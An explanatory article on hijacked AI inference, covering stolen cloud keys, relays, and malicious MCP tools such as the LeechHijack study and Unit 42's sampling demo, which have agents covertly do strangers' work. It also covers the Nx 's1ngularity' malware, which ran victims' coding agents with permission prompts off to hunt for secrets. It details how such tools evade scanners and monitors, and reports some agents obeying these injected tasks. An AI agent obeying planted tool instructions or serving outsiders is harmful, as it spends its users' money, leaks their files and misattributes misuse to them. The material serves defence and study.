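# Hijacked model inference as a channel for covert use of AI capabilities

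## How access to AI models works and how it is hijacked

Hijacked inference is an outsider's use of an AI model through access, computers or an agent's authority that nobody granted for that use. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. For the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, every run costs money, falls under the provider's rules, and usually leaves a record under somebody's account. An outsider who runs the model through another party's account, agent or server can avoid all three. Security companies have reported the practice since May 2024, and by early 2026 criminals were reselling the access they had taken. Most of the methods work because a provider can check a credential very well but can hardly check who is using it.

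### An ordinary request

A programmer at a small firm asks a coding agent why the firm's invoicing software keeps crashing. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools, meaning programs that read files, search the web or query a database. The agent software runs on her laptop, but the model runs in the data centre of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon.

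*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. The programmer signs in once, and the service gives her software a credential, which the software attaches to every request. The provider's servers check that the credential is valid, look up the account behind it, and check what that account may use and how much of its allowance is left. The request reaches the model only after these checks. The provider then sends the answer back to the laptop and records the usage against the account.

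Software that a company writes for itself usually accesses a model with an API key rather than through a sign-in page. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another, and the key is a secret string that lets software use the model and charges the use to an account. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number because anyone who obtains it can run up charges for the owner. Many firms instead buy model access from a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the credentials for a firm's storage and servers may also give access to models. A cloud credential can therefore be worth more to a thief than an API key, even if its owner has never used AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that intruders sometimes turn on the AI service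 themselves.

The model cannot open the programmer's files on its own, so its first output is a request for a tool, which a third party often provides. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and its website compares it to a USB-C port. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three parts. The host is the application the user sees, the client is the component inside it that manages connections, and the server is the external program that offers the tools. When the model names a tool, the client asks the user for permission, passes the call to the server and receives the result. The model then runs again to process the result, which adds another charge. Its input now includes text from the server's operator, who may well be a stranger to the firm, alongside the programmer's question.

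MCP also let a tool server send its own prompt to the client, which ran it on the user's model and returned the answer. This mechanism, called sampling, let a small tool offer AI features without its developer paying for a model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* marks it as deprecated from the protocol version of 28 July 2026 and tells developers to call a provider with their own key, though sampling keeps working on older connections for at least twelve months.

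### The bill, the rules and the log

Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, gives the prices AWS then charged for Claude 2, a long-superseded Anthropic model: $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. At those prices, a question with 2,000 tokens of code attached and a 500-token answer cost 2.8 cents.

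A quota limits how much an account may use in a given time, so it also caps what a thief can spend, though the cap may be high. Brucato calculated that, in the worst case for that model, an intruder using the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average of 1.6 cents per thousand, would cost the victim $8 a minute. Doing so in four of Amazon's regions for a whole day would cost $46,080. Customers can set lower limits, but OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* points out that spending alerts alone don't stop any requests, and that a limit which does stop them can also block the customer's legitimate ones.

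The provider's rules also apply to the account. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". The since-replaced 2024 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* made the customer pay all fees its account incurred, required it to make reasonable efforts to keep its users within the acceptable use policy, and let Anthropic suspend it if one of them broke that policy. OpenAI automates much of its enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

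Such penalties can be aimed more narrowly. A business with many users can attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, and OpenAI can then block that code without blocking the rest of the organisation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for requests that the web-hosting company Vercel forwards to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifiers without requiring them, and the customer's own software supplies the code, so it can identify a user no more reliably than the customer can.

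AWS offers two logs that a customer can check after a theft. CloudTrail, the general activity log, records that somebody called a model. The sample entry Brucato prints has fields for the time, the account, the user name and key, the network address and the sending software, but not for the prompt or the answer. Those are stored in a second log, which AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states is off by default. Once on, it stores the account number, the caller's identity, the model, the token counts and the text in both directions. Amazon fills in every field except one optional set of tags, so a caller cannot simply type in a false name.

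AWS also runs a newer endpoint (an address to which software sends requests), and the second log does not currently record calls made there. CloudTrail also omits them unless the customer configures and pays for the extra records. A firm using this endpoint on the default settings would have little record of the calls besides its bill.

None of this causes trouble for the programmer, because her firm pays for the question, the firm's agreement with the provider covers it, and any log shows her own login.

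### The routes to hijacked inference

The security industry's term is LLMjacking. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* credits it to the company's Threat Research Team, whose findings Brucato published on 6 May 2024. Morin (2026), also writing for Sysdig, explains in *LLMjacking* that the team modelled the word on cryptojacking, the unauthorised use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and on proxyjacking. At first it referred to hijacking with stolen cloud credentials. Morin's definition adds compromised APIs and exposed endpoints, but it covers only models hosted in the cloud, and it does not clearly include an agent that does a stranger's work while its owner is using it. Hijacked inference is a broader term that covers six routes.

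The first runs through a tool or web page that redirects an agent. The owner connects the agent to a tool, or sends it to read a page, and the text that comes back contains instructions for extra work. Unit 42 demonstrated this in the lab with a tool that summarised code and, through sampling, also had the user's model write a story. The story used about 1,000 words' worth of the user's credit. The chat window showed only the summary, while the story went to the tool server's log. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the covert use of an agent's computing in the same setting, where users tend to trust third-party tools without checking them.

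Malware can also use an agent already installed on the victim's machine. Coding agents often stay signed in, so a malicious program that can start one does not need to steal a password or key.

A third method is to repurpose product chatbots, the language models that companies put on their websites to answer customers. Hou and colleagues cite a project that turned the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a backend for programming tools. They group it with other projects that repackage free trials and allowances as general-purpose access, where the provider itself may bear the cost.

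Some organisations run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware and leave the server reachable from the internet without a login. Outsiders can then use the model without first stealing anything. Morin describes automated scanning for such servers and warns that strangers often find and test an exposed one within hours.

In the case that gave LLMjacking its name, intruders broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from it to gain access to AI models. Brucato's team found that they were using a script that could check credentials against ten AI services. At that stage, the script only checked what each credential could do and what quota it had, without sending any real questions.

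The sixth route, the relay, usually depends on one or more of the others. A relay takes requests from its own customers and passes them to a model under other accounts. Many relays are legitimate businesses that providers have authorised. However, the Sysdig researchers found signs of relay software that pooled compromised accounts behind a single address, so that customers could use them without seeing the credentials. Hou and colleagues add that a relay may run its own logins, usage limits and charges. The relay's operator may therefore hold proper customer records.

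### The same request, hijacked

Suppose someone at the programmer's firm accidentally pastes its API key into public code. Anthropic lists this among the most frequent causes of leaks. GitHub scans public code for Claude keys, and Anthropic deactivates the ones it finds, but a key that leaks elsewhere may stay live for longer. A stranger copies the key and asks the model for a batch of phishing emails. The provider's servers make the same checks as before and find that the key is valid, the account is in good standing and there is quota left. Unless the model's safeguards lead it to refuse, it writes the emails and the servers send them to the stranger.

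The bill is accurate, but the wrong party pays it. This is compute theft, in which the victim pays for, or loses the use of, the computing that an outsider consumes. Losing access can do more harm than the charges. Once the stranger has used up the quota, the programmer's own question about the invoicing software returns an error.

The provider enforces its ban on phishing as designed, but the enforcement affects the firm. The warning email goes to the firm's administrator, and a suspension would cut off the firm's staff. Request laundering means sending forbidden requests through another party's account or agent so that they appear to be that party's. The stranger gains the firm's clean history and its plausible business reasons for using a model. If the provider closes the account, he loses a key that cost him nothing.

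The log entry is also correct, in that someone did use this key to make this call. An investigator goes wrong by assuming that the key's owner made the request. Attribution loss means that a provider's records no longer show who asked for an output. The extent of the loss depends on how the access was hijacked. With a stolen key, the network address and the sending software will often differ from the firm's usual ones, which gives an investigator a lead. If a malicious tool had redirected the programmer's agent instead, the request would have left her laptop, over her connection, during a session she had opened herself.

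| Route | Who pays | Whom the records name | What may look out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or page redirects an agent | The agent's user | The agent's user | Work unrelated to the user's task |
| Malware calls a local agent | The owner of the account on that machine | The same owner | An unfamiliar program starting the agent |
| Product chatbot used for other work | The company behind the chatbot, or the provider | The company | Topics foreign to the product |
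| Unprotected server | The server's owner, in hardware and electricity | Often nobody; no outside provider is involved | Connections from unknown addresses |
| Stolen credential | The credential's owner | The credential's owner | New addresses, regions or software |
| Relay | The owners of the pooled accounts | Whichever account carried the request | Many unrelated kinds of work under one account |

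The three harms do not always occur together. Someone who gets free programming help from a restaurant's chatbot commits compute theft, but their requests may all comply with the model provider's content rules. A relay that pays in full for every account it uses steals no compute, but the provider still never learns the names of the relay's customers.

MITRE ATT&CK describes this type of attack as hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary features of the system. That seems too pessimistic for stolen keys, since a firm can restrict its keys to its own network addresses, as OpenAI recommends. It is much more accurate for a redirected agent, whose requests have the expected address, key and user.

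### Wasted tokens and stolen models

Some attackers aim only to run up a victim's bill. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this as resource exhaustion or "denial of wallet", in which an adversary uses crafted chains of tools to set off endless model calls. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote tool descriptions that made agents more likely to pick a malicious tool, then tuned the tool's replies to steer what the agents did next. In the scenario aimed at waste, token costs rose to 32.4 times the normal level.

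Hijacked inference differs from resource exhaustion in that an output reaches the outsider. Unit 42's hidden story is a borderline case, which the team discusses as both resource theft and resource exhaustion. A made-up story is worth nothing to a thief, but the text did reach the tool server, and a useful task could have taken its place. The distinction matters for detection because a saboteur wants a large bill, while a hijacker loses access if the bill alarms the victim. Otherwise, as Brucato observes, a hijacker has no reason to be thrifty, since someone else pays for the tokens.

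Stealing a model is a different crime from hijacking access to it. Someone who copies a model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, can run the model indefinitely on their own hardware. A hijacker never receives the parameters, so they need to send a new request for each answer, and they lose access when the owner revokes the key or closes the server. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, lists model replication, which targets the model, separately from API key stealing, which targets the system around it.

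Inference hijacking and model theft can still overlap. *SoK* (2025), a survey of watermarking for language models, cautions that withholding the parameters from API users does not rule out model stealing. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to send a model many questions, collect the answers, and train a competing model on the pairs. This takes a lot of inference, which hijacked accounts could supply. Brucato thought resale was the more likely motive in the 2024 case, but named the extraction of training data as another possibility.

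## A malicious tool that gives an agent a stranger's work

Suppose a programmer connects her agent to a free MCP tool that formats data. The tool works well, but the text it returns occasionally contains a question unrelated to her data. Her agent answers the question and then finishes her task, while the tool's author collects the answer. She pays for the inference used to answer the stranger's question, and because she still gets her formatted file, she has no reason to suspect it.

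Zhang and colleagues built and tested such an attack, called LeechHijack, in December 2025. Most earlier research on malicious tools dealt with what they call explicit toxicity, in which an attacker breaks a security rule and does visible damage, for instance by stealing files. They study what they call implicit toxicity, which is harm that a tool does without exceeding its permissions.

### What the attacker needs

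The paper assumes that the attacker is an outside developer who can publish an MCP tool and run a server for it to contact. This attacker cannot read the agent's memory, alter the model or change the sandbox in which the tool runs.

The attacker needs somebody to connect the malicious tool. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption too restrictive, because getting users to install or trust an unverified server is hard in practice. They instead studied instructions planted in the posts and documents that legitimate tools fetch. Of the 12,230 tools they surveyed on 1,360 MCP servers, 1,062 could play a part in such an attack. Their study was about stealing private data, but an attacker could in principle steal inference the same way if one of the victim's tools could send the answer out.

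Their objection is weaker when an agent picks its own tools from an open catalogue. Li and colleagues replaced legitimate tools with malicious ones in a test collection of 527 tools. Agents running GLM-4.6, the model the team had used to tune the malicious tools, called them in 93.6% of tasks on average. The average for four other models was 63.6%.

### Two stages within the user's permissions

During the implantation stage, the attacker publishes a tool that works as described but also contains a dormant component at the point where the tool returns its results. Anyone who tries the tool at this stage sees only its advertised behavior.

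The exploitation stage begins on a later call, when a condition the attacker chose in advance activates the component. Zhang and colleagues tried conditions based on the wording of the input, the number of calls so far and the sequence of the agent's actions. Once the condition is met, the tool does the user's job but holds back the result. It downloads a task from the attacker's server and returns that to the agent instead. The model treats the task as a further step in the user's work and solves it. To continue, the agent normally calls the tool again, with the answer included in the input. The tool sends the answer to the attacker's server and returns the result it had held back, so the user gets the output she asked for.

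Each of these steps relies on something the user has already allowed. She let the agent call the tool, which must return text to be useful, and the model must read that text to continue. Agents also ordinarily have network access, because they search the web and send email. If the agent runs entirely on her laptop, she usually grants that access to the whole program, so all of its tools share it. A tool that runs on its author's server is already online, on a machine she does not control.

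Zhang and colleagues express the problem as a formula. For an input x, the user expects the tool to return f(x), the result of its advertised function. The malicious version returns f(x) + δ, where δ is the extra work. The two parts need not arrive together, but both are text that comes through the same channel, so a rule about what the tool may access cannot separate them.

The permissions in this chain don't specify whose questions the model may answer. If the client asked the programmer to approve the extra call, the request would look routine unless she read the input and noticed that it contained an answer to a question she hadn't asked.

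### The success rate and the overhead

The attacker's tasks in the experiments were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The users' tasks came from GAIA, a set of multi-step problems that require web searches, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team hid the attack in tools for research, browser automation, file handling and software development.

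The team ran DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in a local copy of OpenManus, an agent framework. They also tried DeepSeek in a cloud-hosted copy of OpenManus and in two other agents, Pydantic-AI and OWL, which used tools on remote servers.

The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. The figures behind its headline measure something stricter, which is how many of the injected exam questions the agent answered correctly. The 77.25% is the average of six such results, all of them for DeepSeek, from three agent set-ups and two kinds of user task. Results for the four models during GAIA tasks varied much more:

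| Model | Published MMLU score | Score on the injected questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.10% | 67.91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.38% | 65.00% |
| GPT-4o | 88.70% | 75.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.40% | 43.62% |

The scores in the last column average 63%. They don't separate questions the model ignored from questions it got wrong, but either way a thief gets noticeably worse answers than a paying customer. The questions were short and self-contained. Zhang and colleagues did not test the hijacked agents on longer jobs, where they expect a lower success rate.

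The overhead figure of 18.62% compares the tokens used by one extra task, input and output together, with those of a normal session. The total for a whole session can rise by more or less than that, because the tool may insert several tasks and the interruption can lead the agent to take a longer or shorter path through the user's own work. For the local copy of OpenManus, the paper gives session totals with and without the attack for 28 combinations of model, tool category and type of user task. The total rose in 22 and fell in six, with changes ranging from a 26% drop to an 89% rise. The simple average of the 28 changes was a rise of about 24%.

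Answering one exam question in these tests used roughly 3,600 to 10,500 tokens, even though the answer may be short. Many of these tokens are input, because the model has to process the session so far along with the new question. At AWS's 2024 input price for Claude 2, 6,000 tokens would cost the victim about five cents, so the attack is worthwhile only if the tool has many users or runs for a long time.

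An extra task added about three seconds on average. DeepSeek's ordinary research sessions on GAIA averaged 119 seconds, with a standard deviation of 122 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay.

Token use varies a lot too. Zhang and colleagues ran each user task five times and took the middle half of the token counts as the normal range. The agent could do one extra task without leaving that range for every category of tool, and up to eight in a row with browser automation. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of the normal range, and a monitor that adds up token use over many sessions has far more data.

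An attack counted as a success only if the agent also did the user's own task about as well as before. The paper concludes that it did, and for DeepSeek in OpenManus the changes were small and went in both directions. Pydantic-AI's accuracy, however, fell in six of seven comparisons, by 7 to 25 percentage points. A user would probably blame the agent for a wrong answer, but a firm that regularly tested its agents might notice a drop of that size after adding a tool.

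### Which defences caught it

Two existing security scanners, MCP-scan and MCP-watch, failed to find the attack. MCP-scan raised one warning, about mathematical symbols in a calculator's description, which was unrelated to the hidden component. MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the malicious tool as in the clean original. Scanners of this type look for code or descriptions that break a rule, and LeechHijack breaks none of the rules they check.

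A scan before installation also cannot catch a tool that becomes malicious later. Zhang and colleagues point out that an author can publish a harmless tool, wait until it is popular and only then start sending tasks. If the tool runs on the author's server, users cannot inspect the change.

The team had more success with a language model that read the full record of each session afterwards. When they asked it directly whether the record showed a backdoor attack through tool calls, it caught 96% of the hijacked sessions from OpenManus running Qwen and cleared 95% of the clean ones. With OWL, whose session histories are more complicated, it caught fewer than 40%. Across the set-ups, it caught 61% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones.

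The researchers also asked the judge more broadly whether the agent had strayed from its task and wasted resources. The judge then caught nearly every hijacked session but also flagged 81% of the clean ones.

Even the narrower question would be hard to use as an alarm, because if one session in a thousand were hijacked, it would produce about 80 false alarms for each real case. It could still help as a second check on sessions that look suspicious for another reason, such as a new tool or an unexplained rise in cost. The judge also needs the text of the tool's replies, so a firm that stores only token counts couldn't use it.

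### Sampling, the official way to borrow a user's model

LeechHijack has to disguise its task as a tool result, but a tool server that uses sampling can openly send its own prompt to the user's model.

Unit 42's story-writing code summariser used this feature. The team built it from a demonstration server published by Anthropic and connected it to an unnamed but widely used coding copilot. The tool added the story instruction to the end of an ordinary summary prompt, and the model returned the summary and the story together. The user saw only the summary because the copilot condensed the tool's output again before displaying it.

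The user could have found the story only by expanding the raw output in the server console, which few people have reason to do. Unit 42 notes that another client might display the full response or warn about hidden content, so the result depends partly on how this copilot presents its answers. In two more tests, the team used the same feature to plant an instruction that changed the copilot's later replies and to write a file to the user's computer without her knowledge.

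The current MCP specification recommends human approval of sampling requests but doesn't require it. According to Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a request, where SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST a requirement. The specification also recommends rate limits, and that applications let users view and edit the prompt and review the answer before it goes to the server. Developers may design the approval screen however they like. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), used the same wording on human approval. A client that runs every sampling request without asking the user therefore goes against the advice but still complies with the standard.

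Approval also has limits as a safeguard. Unit 42's extra instruction came after a legitimate request for a summary, so a user who read only the first lines would have approved it. The team recommends token limits suited to each type of operation. These would probably have been more effective here, because a code summary rarely needs as many tokens as a 1,000-word story.

The version of 28 July 2026 allows a server to send such requests only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions recommended this restriction but did not require it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a prompt therefore never reaches a user "out of nowhere". The rule would not have stopped Unit 42's tool, which made its request while producing a summary that the user wanted.

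In the same version, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) stops servers from starting sampling requests on their own. A server instead states what it needs in its reply to a tool call, and the client repeats the call with the model's answer attached. LeechHijack covertly uses a similar pattern, with a task in the tool's reply and the answer in the next call. Unlike a task hidden in a tool's ordinary output, an official sampling request is labelled, so the client can count it, show it to the user or refuse it.

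Van Gent (2026) proposes phasing out sampling in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, and observes that few clients ever supported it, partly because a correct version needs human approval, rules for choosing a model and security checks. Van Gent also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features. The low take-up limits how many people Unit 42's attack could reach. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling can be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, and the maintainers may wait longer.

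Sampling can give an outsider more than a single answer. An addition to the feature lets servers run whole agent loops "using the client's tokens", in the words of Model Context Protocol, though only under the user's supervision and with clients that support it. Later versions of the protocol will close this route by removing sampling, but LeechHijack never used the feature and would still work.

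### Theft and sabotage

Attacks that only run up the victim's bill can cost far more than LeechHijack does. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studies an extreme case in which, according to the website Aigazine, replies from a seemingly harmless tool server led the agent to call the same tool repeatedly, sometimes with needlessly long inputs. Some tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens, and resource use reached 658 times the normal level. The final answer was still correct, so a user who checked only the answer would have missed the attack.

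An attacker can also waste tokens without a tool. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) added text to prompts, which led reasoning models to keep rechecking their work and increased answer length by up to 31.5 times.

The 32.4-fold cost increase that Li and colleagues achieved applies only to GLM-4.6. When they used the same tools on four other models without retuning the tools, costs averaged 2.7 times the normal level, and on GPT-5 they only doubled. Their measure counts one output token as five input tokens, in line with the prices of leading commercial models.

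A firm that normally spends $100 a day on an agent would spend about $119 if one LeechHijack task ran in every session. It would spend $3,240 at Li and colleagues' highest rate and $65,800 at 658 times the usual cost. The comparison is rough because LeechHijack's overhead counts all tokens equally while *Beyond Max Tokens* counts only output tokens, but the gap is far too large for the choice of measure to explain.

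The gap fits the attackers' motives. A thief needs the tool to stay connected, so he has reason to keep each theft small and avoid disrupting the user's task, while a saboteur may need only one day to do the damage he wants.

A spending limit set at twice the normal daily cost would quickly stop the more extreme sabotage, but a rise of 18.62% would never trigger it.

However, an investigator can't always infer the motive from the size of an increase in token use. Some of LeechHijack's sessions used nearly twice as many tokens as usual, about the same increase as in Li and colleagues' sabotage of GPT-5. What the extra tokens produced would be more informative. Repeated calls and padding suggest sabotage, while a finished answer to an unrelated question, followed by a call that sends it to a third party's tool, suggests theft.

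### Whether anyone has used it

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Unit 42 reports a real case of inference theft through a tool. Zhang and colleagues worked in isolated sandboxes with agents and tools they had deployed themselves, and Unit 42 showed a proof of concept on one copilot. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody does this, since victims would still get the output they wanted and their bills would be only slightly larger.

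Another, simpler explanation is that thieves who only want cheap inference have easier options. A stolen API key gives access to the model at full quality, while LeechHijack requires the thief to write a tool that people want to use and yields only a few thousand tokens at a time.

The tool route is more useful for request laundering, since only the text of the prompts would suggest that someone other than the victim sent them. It is uncertain whether a model would comply with a harmful request, because the LeechHijack tests used harmless exam questions and four models that are old by the standards of late 2026.

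Li and colleagues' results for GPT-5 give some reason to think that newer models resist openly harmful instructions. GPT-5 called the researchers' malicious tools in about two-thirds to three-quarters of tasks, but it never completed the data theft or file tampering requested in the tools' replies.

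## Malware that questioned its victims' own coding agents

Nobody has reported a theft like LeechHijack outside a lab, but in August 2025 malware tried to use hundreds of developers' coding agents to help steal their files. Attackers had inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular build system (software that helps programmers compile and test large projects). On each machine that installed it, the code searched for a coding agent and prompted it to list files worth stealing. Security companies call the incident s1ngularity, after the names of the GitHub repositories where the stolen data appeared.

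### Four hours on npm

Developers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, traces the breach to an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes, which ran with more permissions than it needed. The attackers submitted a change whose title contained commands, and the check executed them. This gave the attackers a token for the project's repository, which they used to run a doctored release process and steal the token for publishing to npm.

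According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the attackers published the malicious versions between 22:32 UTC on 26 August and 0:37 UTC the next day, and npm removed them about two hours later. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that Nx Console, the project's extension for the VS Code editor, installed the malicious versions automatically, so some developers got them without choosing to update.

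The malware ran as soon as the package was installed. An ordinary script collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep keys. It then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded everything there. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attackers chose this method because it spared them from setting up their own servers. Because the repository was public, anyone else could read the data too.

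GitHub disabled the repositories at about 9:00 UTC on 27 August, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, but GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked secrets, found new leaks from that afternoon. Taking the repositories down also did not disable the stolen tokens. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens Wiz examined were still valid on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left about 5% valid.

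During the delay, on 28 August, the attackers began using stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Many of these repositories contained further secrets. A third wave began on 31 August and exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

| | Wiz's count | GitGuardian's count |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in the first wave | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them containing a secret |
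| Distinct secrets in the first wave | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an AI agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Private repositories exposed in the second wave | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

The number of infected machines is unknown. GitGuardian describes its 1,079 repositories as 1,079 compromised systems, but some developers ran the malware more than once and got several repositories. Others may have run it without leaking anything, because it uploaded data only if GitHub's command-line program was available.

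### What the agents did

The malware looked for the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off, so the developer would not have to approve anything. It then had them write a list of file locations, which it used to pick more files to upload.

Wiz found three versions of the request. The first targeted cryptocurrency wallets and key files, while the other two covered text and configuration files more generally. One of them was presented as part of an authorised security test, which led to refusals. Another described the agent's system as Linux, although 85% of the infected systems in GitGuardian's data ran macOS.

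Many attempts failed before the model received a request it could refuse. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude was the most common, while Gemini was on roughly 15% of machines and Q on 5%. Some of these agents had no credit left, lacked working credentials or still needed the developer's approval to run without permission prompts.

Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that reached it. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But Gemini's default settings confine it to the current project's folder, which stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases the agent searched only the folder that held Nx, so the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

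GitGuardian counted 366 systems on which the malware had targeted an agent. Only 95 of them (26%) produced the list. The company thinks many of the agents refused, and some told the attacker that they would not run what looked like a search for credentials. Wiz's figures suggest that refusals explain only part of the shortfall. If about a quarter of the agents complied and another quarter refused, around half failed for other reasons, such as an empty account or a faulty set-up.

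The refusals helped somewhat, but a firm couldn't have relied on them, because the same request might fail on one machine and succeed on another.

The agents' searches yielded little of value. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded from 225 users after these searches and found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The ordinary script had collected most of the 2,000 or more secrets in the first wave without using a model. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, even though the first version of the request included it.

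Most of the valid secrets in those files were for AI services, including Anthropic and OpenAI, or for cloud platforms. The attackers could have used a victim's agent to find a key, then run models with it from their own computers.

### What a model added to a search script

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better to generate the search code with a model in advance, test it and pack it into the malware. The malware would then have worked the same way on every machine, with no refusals and no requests to an AI company.

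The task supports this view. A search command that comes with the operating system can find files by name or type. A model is more useful for reading files and judging which ones matter, but the Nx malware used the agent only to locate them. The agent also gave the attackers little new access, since the malware was already running under the developer's user account and could generally read the same files.

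The agents may have made the malware harder to detect. Many security products look for known pieces of malicious code, and a request in plain English doesn't resemble one. The commands an agent writes in response also vary from run to run. Analysts who run suspicious software on an isolated test machine will see this part of the attack only if the machine has an agent. Security software might also trust a well-known agent more than an unfamiliar script.

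Wiz presents these benefits as theories, and the article's author suspects that the attackers used AI mostly for its novelty. They made little effort to stay hidden. The malware published the stolen data under a recognisable name and changed startup files so that the victim's computer would shut down when a terminal opened. An attacker who wanted to use the agents for months would have had to avoid both.

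### Why the attackers needed no key

The Nx malware started a coding agent that the developer had already signed in to, so the provider received a valid request from her usual account and machine. The provider's records would show that she had asked for a list of configuration files.

Neither Wiz nor GitGuardian reports that a provider penalised a victim for such a request, but automatic enforcement like OpenAI's could not easily have distinguished the victim from the attacker.

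Providers also have a harder time shutting out such malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that called Gemini with a key written into its own code. The Nx attackers, by contrast, had no account of their own to close, and suspending the accounts that sent the requests would have punished the victims.

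Each developer could see only one odd request, but each AI provider received nearly identical ones from many unrelated accounts within about a day, which was a useful clue to the attack. Wiz points out that the providers probably had logs they could investigate, and that they could have cut the campaign off if it had lasted longer.

On the developer's machine, the best clue was the program that started the agent. Package installers rarely have a reason to launch a coding agent, especially with its permission prompts turned off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* advises firms to watch agents as closely as they watch administrators' command-line tools, and to look for unusual jobs such as inventories of sensitive files. Developers also start agents from their own scripts, so a firm would need to know which programs normally launch them.

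### QUIETVAULT and a breach that followed

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT that used AI tools on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. QUIETVAULT is Google's name for the malicious code in the Nx packages, so this was not a separate attack.

Google Cloud later reported how the malware affected one company, whose breach was investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, triggering an update that ran the malware. It stole the employee's GitHub token and tried to search the machine using the AI tool installed on it.

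The intruders got much further with the token than with the agent. Two days later they were exploring the company's GitHub environment, where they found credentials for an account used by automated software. The company had configured its AWS environment to trust requests from GitHub and had given that connection far more access than it needed. Within 72 hours of the first infection, the intruders had made themselves administrators. They opened stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruders.

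In its account, Google Cloud does not attribute any of this to the AI search. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions would have limited the damage whether or not the employee had an agent. The Nx team has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens for publishing and now requires a person to approve each release.

### Other malware that calls a model

Several other programs have called a model while running, but few of them used an agent that belonged to the victim.

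| Malware | How it reached a model | Use against real victims |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | The victim's own agent | Released to users, but the command failed |
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug, mid-2025 | Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen tokens | Yes, in Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX, June 2025 | Gemini's API, with a key in the code | None known; still in development or testing |
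| QUIETVAULT, August 2025 | The victim's own agents | Yes, in the Nx attack |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | A locally run model | None; an academic project |
| Altered Trivy extension, February 2026 | The victim's own agents | Released to users; no stolen data found in public |

The code in the Amazon Q extension contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, which would have been sabotage rather than theft. The attacker wrote the command incorrectly, and Amazon said it did not run successfully in any customer's environment.

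PROMPTSTEAL did work, and the Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it the first malware its researchers had seen query a language model in live operations. The program posed as an image generator while it queried an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for commands to collect documents and information about the computer. If Google is right that the access tokens were stolen, these requests also went through someone else's account, though not necessarily the victim's.

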